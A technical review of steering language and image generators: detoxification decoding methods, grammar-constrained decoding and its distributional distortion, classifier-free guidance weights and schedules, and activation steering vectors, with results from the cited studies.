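Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, use one small model that has learned to write under two labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". The model predicts the next token under each label, and Bayes' rule converts the two predictions into the probability that the text so far, plus a candidate token, deserves the desired label. GeDi then sets

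new probability ∝ base probability · (probability of the desired label)^ω

This adds ω times the logarithm of the label probability to each logit. Liu and colleagues used the recommended setting of ω = 30 for detoxification, which greatly amplifies small differences in label probability. A token with a label probability of 0.9 gains a factor of 34 in probability relative to one with 0.8.

GeDi also limits the candidate tokens, but by label probability instead of plausibility. It keeps the tokens with the highest label probability, taking as many as it needs to reach a minimum share of the reweighted probability, plus any other token whose label probability passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues set the minimum share to 20% in their tests, so the filter could discard up to 80% of the probability. Krause and colleagues added the filter to steer more aggressively, and it does not protect fluency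 the way DExperts' truncation does.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. Bayes' rule combines this prediction with the base model's token probabilities. A classifier that gives one score per text has to run separately for every candidate token, and vocabularies often have more than 20,000 tokens. Scoring only the base model's most probable tokens avoids most of these runs and also keeps implausible tokens out of the output.

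Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), change the model's stored internal activations instead. Before each token, PPLM takes 3 to 10 small steps in the direction that a classifier favours. Without a check, they warn, the text drifts into low-probability nonsense that fools the classifier. PPLM has two safeguards against this. One is a penalty on the KL divergence from the unmodified prediction, similar in purpose to the penalty in controlled decoding. The other mixes the base distribution back in:

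new probability ∝ modified^γ · base^(1 − γ)

The mixed logits are the base logits plus γ times the change, so a γ of 0.9 removes a tenth of the change. Dathathri and colleagues recommend values from 0.8 to 0.95, which offer little protection against a severe error. If the activation changes raise a token's probability from one in a million to 50%, mixing at γ = 0.9 still leaves it at 13% or more.

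### Fluency as control gets stronger

In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They used 10,000 non-toxic prompts (1,000 for PPLM, which is slow) and sampled 25 short continuations of each. They rated toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic scorer, and measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
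|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts with only the anti-expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most and raised perplexity far less than GeDi. Leaving out its non-toxic expert raised perplexity to 52.0 and made the continuations more repetitive. PPLM raised perplexity and barely reduced toxicity in the detoxification test, even though its settings included both safeguards. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to make text more positive, perplexity reached 142, compared with 29 for the unmodified model, because a few outputs were extremely improbable.

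When Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 to control sentiment, perplexity rose smoothly as the intervention got stronger. At α = 3.2, the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts rose from 50.0% to 94.5%, and perplexity rose from 29.3 to 45.8. They chose this strength because beyond it, each gain in sentiment control came with a larger loss of fluency.

Human raters saw only one strength for each task, so their judgments don't show how the results change with strength. In the detoxification test, they found DExperts as fluent as unmodified GPT-2, even though its perplexity was 27% higher. They picked DExperts as the less toxic of the two 10% more often than they picked GPT-2.

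Fluency ratings can also miss lost content. In a small rewriting trial, Liu and colleagues steered "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" towards positive sentiment. The result was "A very nice restaurant", which is fluent and positive but omits the complaint.

### Does editing logits break text sooner than editing activations?

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, argue that collapse is inevitable when methods based on logits become strong enough, and that working in activations can largely avoid it. Their method, DeStein, takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts with the same meaning and averages the difference in activations at each attention head. It adds this difference while the model runs, with more weight at heads where a simple classifier can tell the two kinds of text apart.

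Their main comparison favors DeStein. On 10,000 prompts, half of them toxic, it lowered the average toxicity of each prompt's most toxic continuation from 0.557 to 0.203, at a perplexity of 37.8. DExperts reached 0.270 at a perplexity of 74.4, and GeDi reached 0.416 at 67.6. But the comparison uses only one setting per method, so it can't show how quickly each method deteriorates. The DExperts result is also surprisingly poor, since its perplexity on non-toxic prompts was 67.0, about twice what Liu and colleagues had measured. A higher strength or a different order of truncation could produce this gap.

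Li, Jiang and colleagues report results across a range of strengths only for DeStein, whose output also deteriorates as strength increases. As its strength rose from 0.1 to 0.6, toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.107 and perplexity rose from 27.0 to 66.4. At still higher strengths, after toxicity had fallen to 0.030, the text broke down. They consider this harmless because nobody would need stronger control. Moving the edit from the attention heads to the feedforward parts of the network raised perplexity to 148 and left toxicity at 0.404, so editing activations does not in itself prevent side effects.

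A later paper, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), provides a better test. It reran several methods on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The methods included RAD, which uses a learned reward model to adjust next-token probabilities, at several strengths. GPT-2 Large generated three continuations of each prompt at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding.

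| Method | What it changes | Average worst toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Nothing | 0.591 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | Logits | 0.527 | 4.2 |
| GeDi | Logits | 0.297 | 7.5 |
| RAD, strength 50 | Logits | 0.209 | 5.5 |
| RAD, strength 100 | Logits | 0.134 | 7.2 |
| RAD, strength 300 | Logits | 0.070 | 19.5 |
| RAD, strength 500 | Logits | 0.062 | 35.8 |
| Toxification Reversal | Activations | 0.334 | 6.6 |
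| DeStein | Activations | 0.116 | 8.7 |

RAD deteriorates badly at high strengths, as Li, Jiang and colleagues would predict, but the two methods perform similarly at the toxicity level DeStein reached. At strength 100, RAD had a slightly worse toxicity score than DeStein but a lower perplexity, and it produced toxic text for fewer prompts (4.6% against 6.2%).

DeStein did better on two sets of milder prompts. On one, it lowered toxicity from 0.179 to 0.055 at a perplexity of 5.8, while RAD had a perplexity of 10.2 at a toxicity of 0.057. On the other, DeStein reached 0.020, and no strength of RAD went below 0.031. These results favour DeStein at very low levels of toxicity, though Saglam and Kalogerias ran it at only one strength. They don't show that editing activations is generally safer than editing logits. Toxification Reversal also edits activations, and in all three sets some setting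 of RAD beat it on both toxicity and perplexity.

Detoxifying a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DeStein also lowered its accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 55.7% to 53.0%. Li, Jiang and colleagues did not report this test for DExperts or GeDi, so the result doesn't show which kind of edit preserves more ability.

### Temperature and the choice of scorer

DExperts had little effect in the 2026 test. The prompts were harder than in 2021, and the low temperature probably also mattered, since small changes to the logits rarely alter near-greedy output. SASA, a logit method from 2025, had a much larger effect at a higher temperature. With a strength of 100, it lowered the worst toxicity only from 0.591 to 0.579 at a temperature of 0.1, but from 0.912 to 0.448 at a temperature of 1 with 25 continuations per prompt.

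Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, edits the vectors that represent the prompt instead of the logits. It makes small changes, checks the toxicity of the resulting continuation, and stops once the score falls below 0.5. On the prompts in the table, TIDE reached a toxicity of 0.156 and RAD 0.209, both at a perplexity of 5.5. However, these ratings came from the same scorer that TIDE had used to check its changes. When a different scorer rated the same continuations, the gap was smaller, with TIDE at 0.114 and RAD at 0.121. TIDE also took about 4.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.6 for RAD.

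### When perplexity and readers disagree

These studies rely heavily on perplexity, which depends on the model that measures it. Saglam and Kalogerias found that outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had lower perplexity than those from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (3.5 against 4.3) when a larger model from the same family scored each set. When one Qwen model scored the same two sets, the order reversed (4.5 against 4.1).

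Detoxification makes perplexity even harder to interpret, because a model trained on web text assigns low probability to a polite continuation of an abusive prompt, however well written it is. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022) gives evidence that this matters. Its method adds one transformer layer on top of GPT-2, trained to make toxic and non-toxic texts easier to tell apart inside the model. The layer produces toxic and non-toxic logits, and the decoder starts from the non-toxic logits and lowers the logit of any token that the toxic ones favour.

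On toxic prompts, the new method's output had a perplexity of 160, compared with 96 for DExperts and 59 for unmodified GPT-2. Yet when 45 people scored continuations of 20 prompts from 1 to 5, they rated the new method's as more fluent and more grammatical than those of both DExperts and GeDi. Coherence ratings did not differ significantly. Perplexity therefore put DExperts and the new method in the opposite order from these readers' ratings of fluency and grammar.

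This doesn't show that fluency was unharmed, because Kwak and colleagues didn't ask people to rate unmodified GPT-2. Their method's average fluency score was only 3.39, and they acknowledge that it sometimes produces incoherent text to avoid toxic language. The human ratings of DExperts are more useful for comparison with the original model. When Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer continuations of 30 negative prompts towards positive text, raters preferred their fluency to that of unmodified GPT-2's continuations.

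### Masks that guarantee a form

A mask removes tokens completely. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the usual method for structured output. The developer writes a formal grammar, a set of rules that define every valid output. A JSON schema, which lists the fields and value types that a piece of JSON must contain, can serve as the grammar. At each step, a parser finds the tokens that can't lead to a valid output, and the decoder sets their probabilities to zero. If generation finishes, the output is certain to follow the rules.

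The mask depends only on whether a token can lead to a valid output, not on how likely the model is to produce one from there. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example, adapted from Park and colleagues (2024). A model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar allows 00000, or a 1 followed by any four digits, which makes 17 valid strings. These strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

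The first digit can be 0 or 1, so the mask changes nothing at that step, but after a 0 it forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore comes up half the time, 8.5 times as often as it should, and each of the other 16 strings comes up one time in 32.

Truncation at a single token gave the closest possible distribution to the base, but a sequence of masks may not. Here, masking moves the distribution over whole strings 1.39 nats from the model's own, while discarding the invalid strings and rescaling the rest would move it only 0.63 nats.

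The same thing can happen when a form field allows only "approved" or "not sure". Suppose the model would write "not approved" with probability 0.90, "approved" with 0.09 and "not sure" with 0.01. The mask allows "not" as a first word and then forces "sure", so the output is "not sure" 91% of the time, even though the model gave "approved" nine times the probability of "not sure".

### Correcting the probabilities

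Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced, corrects this distortion. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, it relies on expected future grammaticality, the probability that the unmodified model would go on to finish a valid output from a given beginning. The correct rule is

new probability of a token ∝ base probability · expected future grammaticality after it

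In the five-digit example, a string that starts with 0 has a 1/16 chance of being valid, and one that starts with 1 is certain to be valid. Multiplying each digit's probability of 1/2 by that chance gives weights of 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 for 1, which rescale to the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17. An ordinary mask treats every nonzero chance as 1. FUDGE's classifier estimates a similar chance for attributes such as tone, where no parser can rule tokens out.

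Calculating the exact chance usually takes too much computation, because it involves every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it by sampling repeatedly under the grammar and adjusting the token probabilities as it goes. *TreeCoder* (2025) compares this with two alternatives. One keeps many partial outputs at once and periodically resamples them, and the other repeatedly rewrites part of a complete output. All three approach the correct distribution with enough computation. Generating without constraints and discarding invalid outputs also gives the correct distribution, but if one output in a thousand is valid, finding a valid one takes about a thousand attempts.

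None of these corrections can restore an answer that the grammar excludes. In the form with fixed answers, the corrected probabilities would be 90% for "approved" and 10% for "not sure", even though the model would have written "not approved" if the form had allowed it. Adding that option to the form fixes the problem.

### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

Even a perfect schema could reduce accuracy if writing in a fixed format interferes with working out the answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) compared a strict JSON mode, prompt instructions to use a format, and a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer. It concluded that strict formats may hinder reasoning but can help with classification. On DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis test, JSON mode substantially improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy.

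The two-step method scored almost the same as unrestricted answers. This suggests that the harm comes from imposing the format while the model is still reasoning, since converting a finished answer barely lowers the score. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps classification because it limits the possible answers, and that free text sometimes causes parsing errors. If so, part of the gain may come from correct answers that the scoring software failed to read as free text.

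It is less clear that constraints themselves cause the losses in reasoning. A schema that asks for the answer before the explanation makes the model commit to an answer before working through the problem, and this order could do harm even without a mask. Poor implementation is another possible cause. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can fall significantly when the pieces of a grammar don't match the model's tokens. For example, if a model normally writes a bracket and a quotation mark as one token, a crude mask may force it to write them separately, which it has rarely seen in training. The paper's decoder, DOMINO, enforces the grammar while allowing these combined tokens.

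Results on code are also evidence against a general rule. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints well matched to the target helped a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Weaker models make more errors of form, so a mask can help them more. That benefit could shrink as models improve, while any harm to reasoning might remain.

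A fair test would keep the prompt and field order fixed, turn only the mask on and off, and count the answers that change from right to wrong. Comparing free text with JSON mode can't isolate the mask's effect if the prompt changes too. Until such tests settle the question, letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer avoids most of the risk, but causes a few conversion errors like those that slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's scores in Tam and colleagues' study.

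## Guidance weight and its schedule in image generation

Image generators depend on classifier-free guidance, which has the same formula as contrastive decoding but usually runs at much higher weights. Guidance makes images sharper and closer to the prompt. At high weights, it also makes them more alike, oversaturates their colours and adds artefacts. Developers can limit these side effects by correcting each guided prediction or guiding only some of the steps. The corrections help most at high weights and can make images slightly worse at moderate ones. Guiding only some steps gave large gains on one standard test and small losses on another.

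### What a larger weight does

A diffusion model generates an image over dozens of steps. At each step, it predicts the finished image, and the sampler moves part of the way towards that prediction. The first predictions are close to an average of the training images. The layout takes shape early, while the picture is still mostly noise, and fine detail comes last.

Another way to write the guidance formula is

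guided prediction = conditional + (w − 1) · difference

where the difference is the conditional prediction minus the unconditional one.

The usual measure of image quality is FID, which compares generated images with real ones using features from an image-recognition network; a lower score is better. Realism and variety can also be measured separately. Precision measures realism as the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall measures variety as the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

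In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) measured precision, recall and FID on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Raising a constant guidance weight from 1.2 to 2 increased precision from 0.80 to 0.90, but lowered recall from 0.78 to 0.70 and worsened FID from 1.83 to 5.54.

Text prompts usually need larger weights. In Stable Diffusion XL, an open text-to-image model, raising the guidance weight from 5 to 9 increased the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, only from 0.357 to 0.362, while FID worsened from 24.0 to 26.1. The measured difference between images from the same prompt rose slightly. A loss of variety should have lowered it, but stronger colours may have increased the differences.

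### Keeping predictions in range

Pixel values in the training images of Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, run from −1 to 1. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that large guidance weights push predictions outside this range. At the next step, the model works from this out-of-range output, which is unlike anything in its training, and the errors can build up until the image looks unnatural.

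Static thresholding clips every value to between −1 and 1. This prevents blank images at large weights, but the colours remain oversaturated. Saharia and colleagues therefore introduced dynamic thresholding, which does the following at each step:

1. Set s to a chosen percentile of the absolute pixel values.
2. If s is above 1, clip every value to between −s and s, then divide every value by s. Otherwise, leave the values as they are.

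Suppose four pixels have predicted values of 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and s is 1.5. Static thresholding gives 0.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so the two brightest pixels become identical. Dynamic thresholding gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which keeps them distinct but moves the other two towards mid-grey.

Saharia and colleagues found that dynamic thresholding made images more realistic and helped them match the prompt more closely, especially at very large guidance weights. But Imagen's best FID on the COCO photographs, 7.27, came from a weight of only 1.35 in the model that generates the initial small image.

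Clipping doesn't carry over directly to models such as Stable Diffusion, which work on a compressed representation of the image with no fixed range. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, instead match the spread of the guided prediction to that of the conditional one:

rescaled = guided · (standard deviation of conditional / standard deviation of guided)

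final = φ · rescaled + (1 − φ) · guided

"Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed" recommends φ = 0.7 at a guidance weight of 7.5, because full rescaling (φ = 1) made images look "overly plain". If guidance doubles the spread of the predicted values, this setting reduces it to 1.3 times the spread without guidance. The method multiplies the whole prediction by one number, so it may weaken useful detail along with the excess colour.

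Lin and colleagues report that FID improved from 22.96 to 21.66, but they had also retrained the model with a corrected noise schedule, so the result doesn't show how much the rescaling contributed.

### Projecting out the part that saturates

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, try to remove the excess colour and keep the detail. Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), treats each prediction as a long vector and splits the difference into two parts:

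parallel part = conditional · ⟨difference, conditional⟩ / ⟨conditional, conditional⟩

orthogonal part = difference − parallel part

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The parallel part points along the conditional prediction, so adding it usually multiplies every pixel value by the same number greater than one, much like turning up the contrast.

In a two-pixel image with a conditional prediction of (0.6, 0.8) and a difference of (0.2, 0.1), the part of the difference parallel to the prediction is (0.12, 0.16) and the orthogonal part is (0.08, −0.06). At w = 4, ordinary guidance gives (1.2, 1.1), with both pixels out of range. Using only the orthogonal part gives (0.84, 0.62).

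APG also caps the length of the difference at a radius r, so the guided prediction is never more than (w − 1) · r from the conditional one.

A third component, reverse momentum, carries over a negative multiple of earlier differences:

running difference = new difference + β · previous running difference

With β = −0.75, reverse momentum shrinks a difference that stays the same at every step to 57% of its size, while making one that changes sign at every step grow towards four times its size. APG applies the cap after this calculation, which limits the growth.

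Sadat and colleagues removed each component in turn on a small ImageNet model at w = 4. Saturation here runs from 0 to 1.

| Guidance | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| APG | 6.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| APG without projection | 6.63 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| APG without the cap | 7.93 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| APG without reverse momentum | 6.85 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The cap matters most for FID and recall. Together, the cap and reverse momentum lowered saturation from 0.46 to 0.37. Adding the projection then lowered it by only another 0.04, although Sadat and colleagues credit the projection with most of the reduction.

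The cap, r, needs tuning. Tightening it from 2.5 to 0.25 raised recall to 0.72 but worsened FID to 7.45, and loosening it to 10 was no better than having no cap. APG had little effect on how well images matched the request. A classifier recognised the intended class in 96% of images with APG, compared with 97% under ordinary guidance.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) supports the idea behind the projection in a setup where a weaker model's prediction replaces the unconditional one. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the length of the difference between the two predictions. Projection raised the highest weight that avoided oversaturation from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3, a useful but modest gain.

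### Slow drift in broad areas of colour

Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, explain oversaturation differently. They split each prediction into low frequencies, which carry broad areas of colour and shape, and high frequencies, which carry texture and edges. When they removed the high frequencies, images stayed oversaturated. Setting the low frequencies to zero only in regions that had changed little since the previous step reduced the oversaturation, but doing so in regions that had changed a lot didn't help.

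Their explanation is that small adjustments in the same direction accumulate, and guidance multiplies the total. If a pixel starts at 0.5 and receives ten adjustments of +0.1, their formula takes it to 5.5 at w = 5, far out of range. They argue that larger, fluctuating adjustments correct themselves, and give the example of +0.3 followed by −0.2. But ten adjustments alternating between those values would still take the same pixel to 3.0 at w = 5, so in this example fluctuation slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

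Their method halves the low-frequency part of the difference wherever it has changed little since the last step. They compared it with APG on COCO prompts, using FID:

| Model and weight | Ordinary guidance | APG | Low-frequency method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, w = 5 | 37.45 | 39.40 | 38.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, w = 10 | 37.36 | 36.17 | 34.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, w = 15 | 39.85 | 37.45 | 33.76 |
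| Stable Diffusion XL, w = 5 | 91.35 | 92.54 | 91.67 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, w = 10 | 96.35 | 93.08 | 90.94 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, w = 15 | 112.68 | 105.83 | 94.20 |

Both corrections helped at weights of 10 and 15, but ordinary guidance had the best FID at 5. At a moderate weight there is less damage to repair, and a correction can remove some of the benefit of guidance. The weight at which the corrections start to help depends on the model, since both already beat ordinary guidance at w = 5 on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. At w = 15, the low-frequency method also made images match the prompt slightly less well on both models in the table.

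The two approaches can be combined. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) adds APG's projection to another frequency-based method and reports more realistic colours and fewer artefacts.

### Guiding only the middle steps

The corrections so far apply at every step. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, leave the predictions alone and turn guidance off for part of the process. If σ is the current noise level, the weight is

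w if σ is above the lower limit and no higher than the upper limit, and 1 otherwise

"Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models" argues that guidance at high noise levels, before the layout has settled, pushes images towards a handful of templates for each prompt. At middle noise levels, it makes the model produce clear features. At low noise levels, it has little effect.

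A one-dimensional example shows the harm guidance does in the early steps. The correct outputs form two clusters, and the model's predictions are exact, so guidance can only make the samples worse. At w = 6, applying guidance at every step pushed samples far from the data early on, and one cluster almost vanished. Turning guidance off at high noise levels restored that cluster.

On ImageNet, limiting guidance to an interval improved the best FID of a large model from 1.81 to 1.40, a record at the time. The interval covered only 6 of the 32 steps, with a guidance weight of 2.0, compared with 1.2 for the best constant weight. A smaller model improved from 2.23 to 1.68. The gain came mainly from higher recall, with little change in precision.

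The upper limit matters much more than the lower one, which mostly saves computation. The best limits also depend on the measure used. For the large model, the best interval was 0.19 to 1.61 by FID, but 0.60 to 5.00 by a similar score based on a different network.

Limiting guidance to an interval removes only part of the harm from a high weight. On the small model at w = 4, Sadat and colleagues found that using an interval lowered FID from 10.42 to 7.49, and to 5.29 when combined with APG. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got an FID of 2.23 from the same model with ordinary guidance at w = 1.4. They used five times as many images, which tends to lower FID, but the gap is still large. Choosing a lower weight probably improves FID more than limiting the effects of a high one.

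Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried reducing the weight gradually towards the ends of the interval, but this worked no better than switching it on and off. When they tested steps one at a time, they consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it accumulates over several steps.

### Learning a schedule

Chen, Xu and Bu use optimisation to choose a separate weight for each step. They start by defining the images they want:

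target probability of an image ∝ base probability · (probability that it matches the prompt)^λ

The base probability is the image's probability without a prompt. Minimising the KL divergence of the generated images from this target is the same as maximising

λ · (average log-probability of a match) − KL (generated images from base)

This is the same trade-off between reward and divergence as in controlled decoding, with the match to the prompt as the reward.

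Setting a constant w equal to λ doesn't produce the target. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become either of two images, which match the prompt with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 2, the target squares these probabilities and then averages them, which gives 0.41. Guidance with w = 2 effectively averages first and then squares, which gives 0.25. Grammar masks distort text in a similar way.

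Chen, Xu and Bu show how to estimate both terms of the objective from the conditional and unconditional predictions made during generation. Their algorithm starts with a weight of 1 at every step and generates 128 images. It then works out which weights to raise or lower, treating each image's path as fixed. This is an approximation, because changing an early weight changes every later prediction. The algorithm therefore tests the proposed schedule by generating new images, and keeps the schedule only if the objective improves. Fifteen rounds take about 15 minutes on one GPU.

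The learned schedules use little guidance at high noise levels, more in the middle, and some at selected low levels. The table compares FID for schedules with similar average weights:

| Test and average weight | Constant | Interval | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 | 1.83 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| ImageNet, 2 | 5.54 | 3.53 | 2.38 |
| COCO, 5 | 24.04 | 24.39 | 24.04 |
| COCO, 7 | 25.08 | 25.51 | 24.69 |
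| COCO, 9 | 26.07 | 26.80 | 25.38 |

On ImageNet, both schedules clearly beat a constant weight, though the hand-set interval was slightly better than the learned schedule at the lower average weight. The COCO results give much weaker support for using a schedule. The interval had a worse FID than a constant weight in all three comparisons, and its images matched the prompts less well. The learned schedule improved FID by at most 0.7 and the CLIP score by less than 0.001, and the researchers report no error bars. A constant weight of 5 had a better FID than the learned schedule at an average weight of 9.

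Comparing schedules by average weight may put interval guidance at a disadvantage. If the interval covers half the steps and the weight is 1 elsewhere, an average of 7 requires a weight of 13 inside it. Interval guidance still produced the most varied images for each prompt.

The clearest example in favor of weaker early guidance uses the prompt "a photo of four cups". With a constant weight of 9, strong guidance turned a vague dark patch into the beginnings of a fifth cup, which later steps sharpened, so the finished image had five cups. With the learned schedule, the patch stayed vague for longer and then disappeared, leaving four. This is one chosen example, but it fits a broader comparison in which Chen, Xu and Bu guided only one range of noise levels at a time. Guidance at high noise changed the layout most, while guidance at low noise mainly changed local details.

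### Guidance weights for text

Usable guidance weights are much smaller for text than for images. A weight of 7.5 is ordinary for Stable Diffusion but would be extreme for a language model. If the prompt makes one token twice as likely and leaves another unchanged, guidance at that weight would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by a further factor of about 90.

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* mostly uses a guidance weight of 1.5. At that weight, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, and its score on easy science questions rose from 52.5% to 58.9%. But its accuracy on trivia fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. All four LLaMA sizes did worse on trivia, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Contrastive decoding also reduced factual recall at a strength of 0.5,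 which is equivalent to a guidance weight of 1.5.

The same paper tested a range of weights on 164 programming tasks with a small code model:

| Guidance weight | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Light guidance slightly improved results on single attempts, but every weight above 1 reduced the share of tasks solved in 100 attempts. The model stopped solving many tasks that it had occasionally solved without guidance. This resembles the loss of variety in images, and it matters when a developer generates many solutions and keeps one that passes a test. On mathematics problems with written reasoning, large weights still produced answers in the right format, but fewer were correct.

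Higher weights worked for chatbots. A blind comparison with 611 votes tested replies to an edited system prompt with and without guidance, which contrasted that prompt with the default one. At a weight of 3, voters judged the guided reply better at following the system prompt 75% of the time, and relevance to the user's question didn't suffer. Relevance declined at weights of 4 and above.

Some newer language models generate text by diffusion. They start with every token masked and fill in the text over many steps, so a developer can schedule guidance as in an image generator. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) tested one such model on 13 kinds of task that set constraints on the output, using 200 prompts for each kind and a guidance weight of 3 on the scale used here. Every kind of task included some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed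 it, some that guidance harmed, and some that failed either way. Strong guidance can also reduce fluency, although moderate guidance can improve it.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated when each prompt no longer needed guidance and switched it off at that point. For prompts that needed guidance, the benefit often came early. On all 13 tasks, success rates stayed within a preset margin of those with full guidance, even though many tokens were still masked when guidance stopped. Estimating when to stop required running each prompt repeatedly, so the schedule is not yet practical.

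In contrast, *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) reports that early guidance harms quality and late guidance can improve it. Both results could be right, because Zhou and colleagues measured whether the text met a constraint, not its overall quality. Early guidance may get a required word into a sentence but also make the sentence worse.

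## What happens as steering strength grows

Activation steering, like guidance, can be set too strong. A weak steering vector raises the probability of the words a developer wants and does little damage, but with a very strong one, the output stops depending on the prompt. As strength increases, the damage on average grows at first with the square of the strength, although weak steering can still improve results on a particular task. Methods that rotate an activation without lengthening it sometimes allow stronger steering, but they don't prevent collapse.

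### Building a steering vector

Most steering vectors are differences of means. To make one for joy, a researcher records the residual stream at one layer, averages it over texts that express joy and over texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first.

Averaging removes most of what varies from one text to the next and keeps what separates the two sets, which can include accidental differences. If the joyful texts happen to contain more exclamation marks, steering with the vector will probably produce more of them too.

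To build steering vectors, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a language model write 500 texts for each concept, such as joy, evil or mathematics. For contrast, they used either texts about the opposite concept or texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. Vectors built from only ten texts of each kind still worked.

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are differences of means for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one from just a written description of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) built them for 53 traits by having each model answer questions under two instructions, one to show the trait and one not to.

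### A simplified model of steering

To work out what α does, Taimeskhanov and colleagues make some strong assumptions:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and a context contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token is more likely after a context that shares its concept, and nothing else about the context affects its probability.
- The model has no layers. It stores one vector for each context, and a single matrix converts that vector into logits.
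- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words. The simplification makes the effect of steering easy to calculate, because nothing comes between the added vector and the logits:

new probability ∝ base probability · exp(α · M)

Here M is a token's average log-probability in the contexts that express the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting ones. It is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The formula resembles contrastive decoding, with the two sets of contexts in place of the expert and amateur models, but M does not depend on the current prompt.

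Suppose a model is completing "Today I feel" and a developer steers it towards joy. With invented values for M, the probabilities change like this:

| Next token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tired" | −1 | 50% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| "fine" | 0 | 40% | 44% | 24% | 6% | 0.2% |
| "happy" | 1 | 9% | 27% | 40% | 29% | 6% |
| "ecstatic" | 2 | 1% | 8% | 33% | 64% | 94% |
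| Both joyful words | | 10% | 35% | 72% | 93% | 99.8% |

### Rising and falling tokens

A token gains probability while its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. Steering keeps raising that average because it moves probability towards tokens with a high M. The probability of most tokens therefore rises and then falls. In the example, "fine" peaks at α = 0.7 and "happy" at α = 2.0. Tokens outside the target concept always peak earlier than those inside it because their M is lower. Only the tokens with the highest and lowest M never change direction, so "ecstatic" keeps rising and "tired" keeps falling.

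Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that a middle range of strengths is useful, where the target words have become more likely but the distribution hasn't yet collapsed onto a few tokens. At α = 2, the model in the example usually writes one of two joyful words. At α = 5, it almost always writes "ecstatic". The peaks also depend on the base probabilities, so the best strength differs between prompts.

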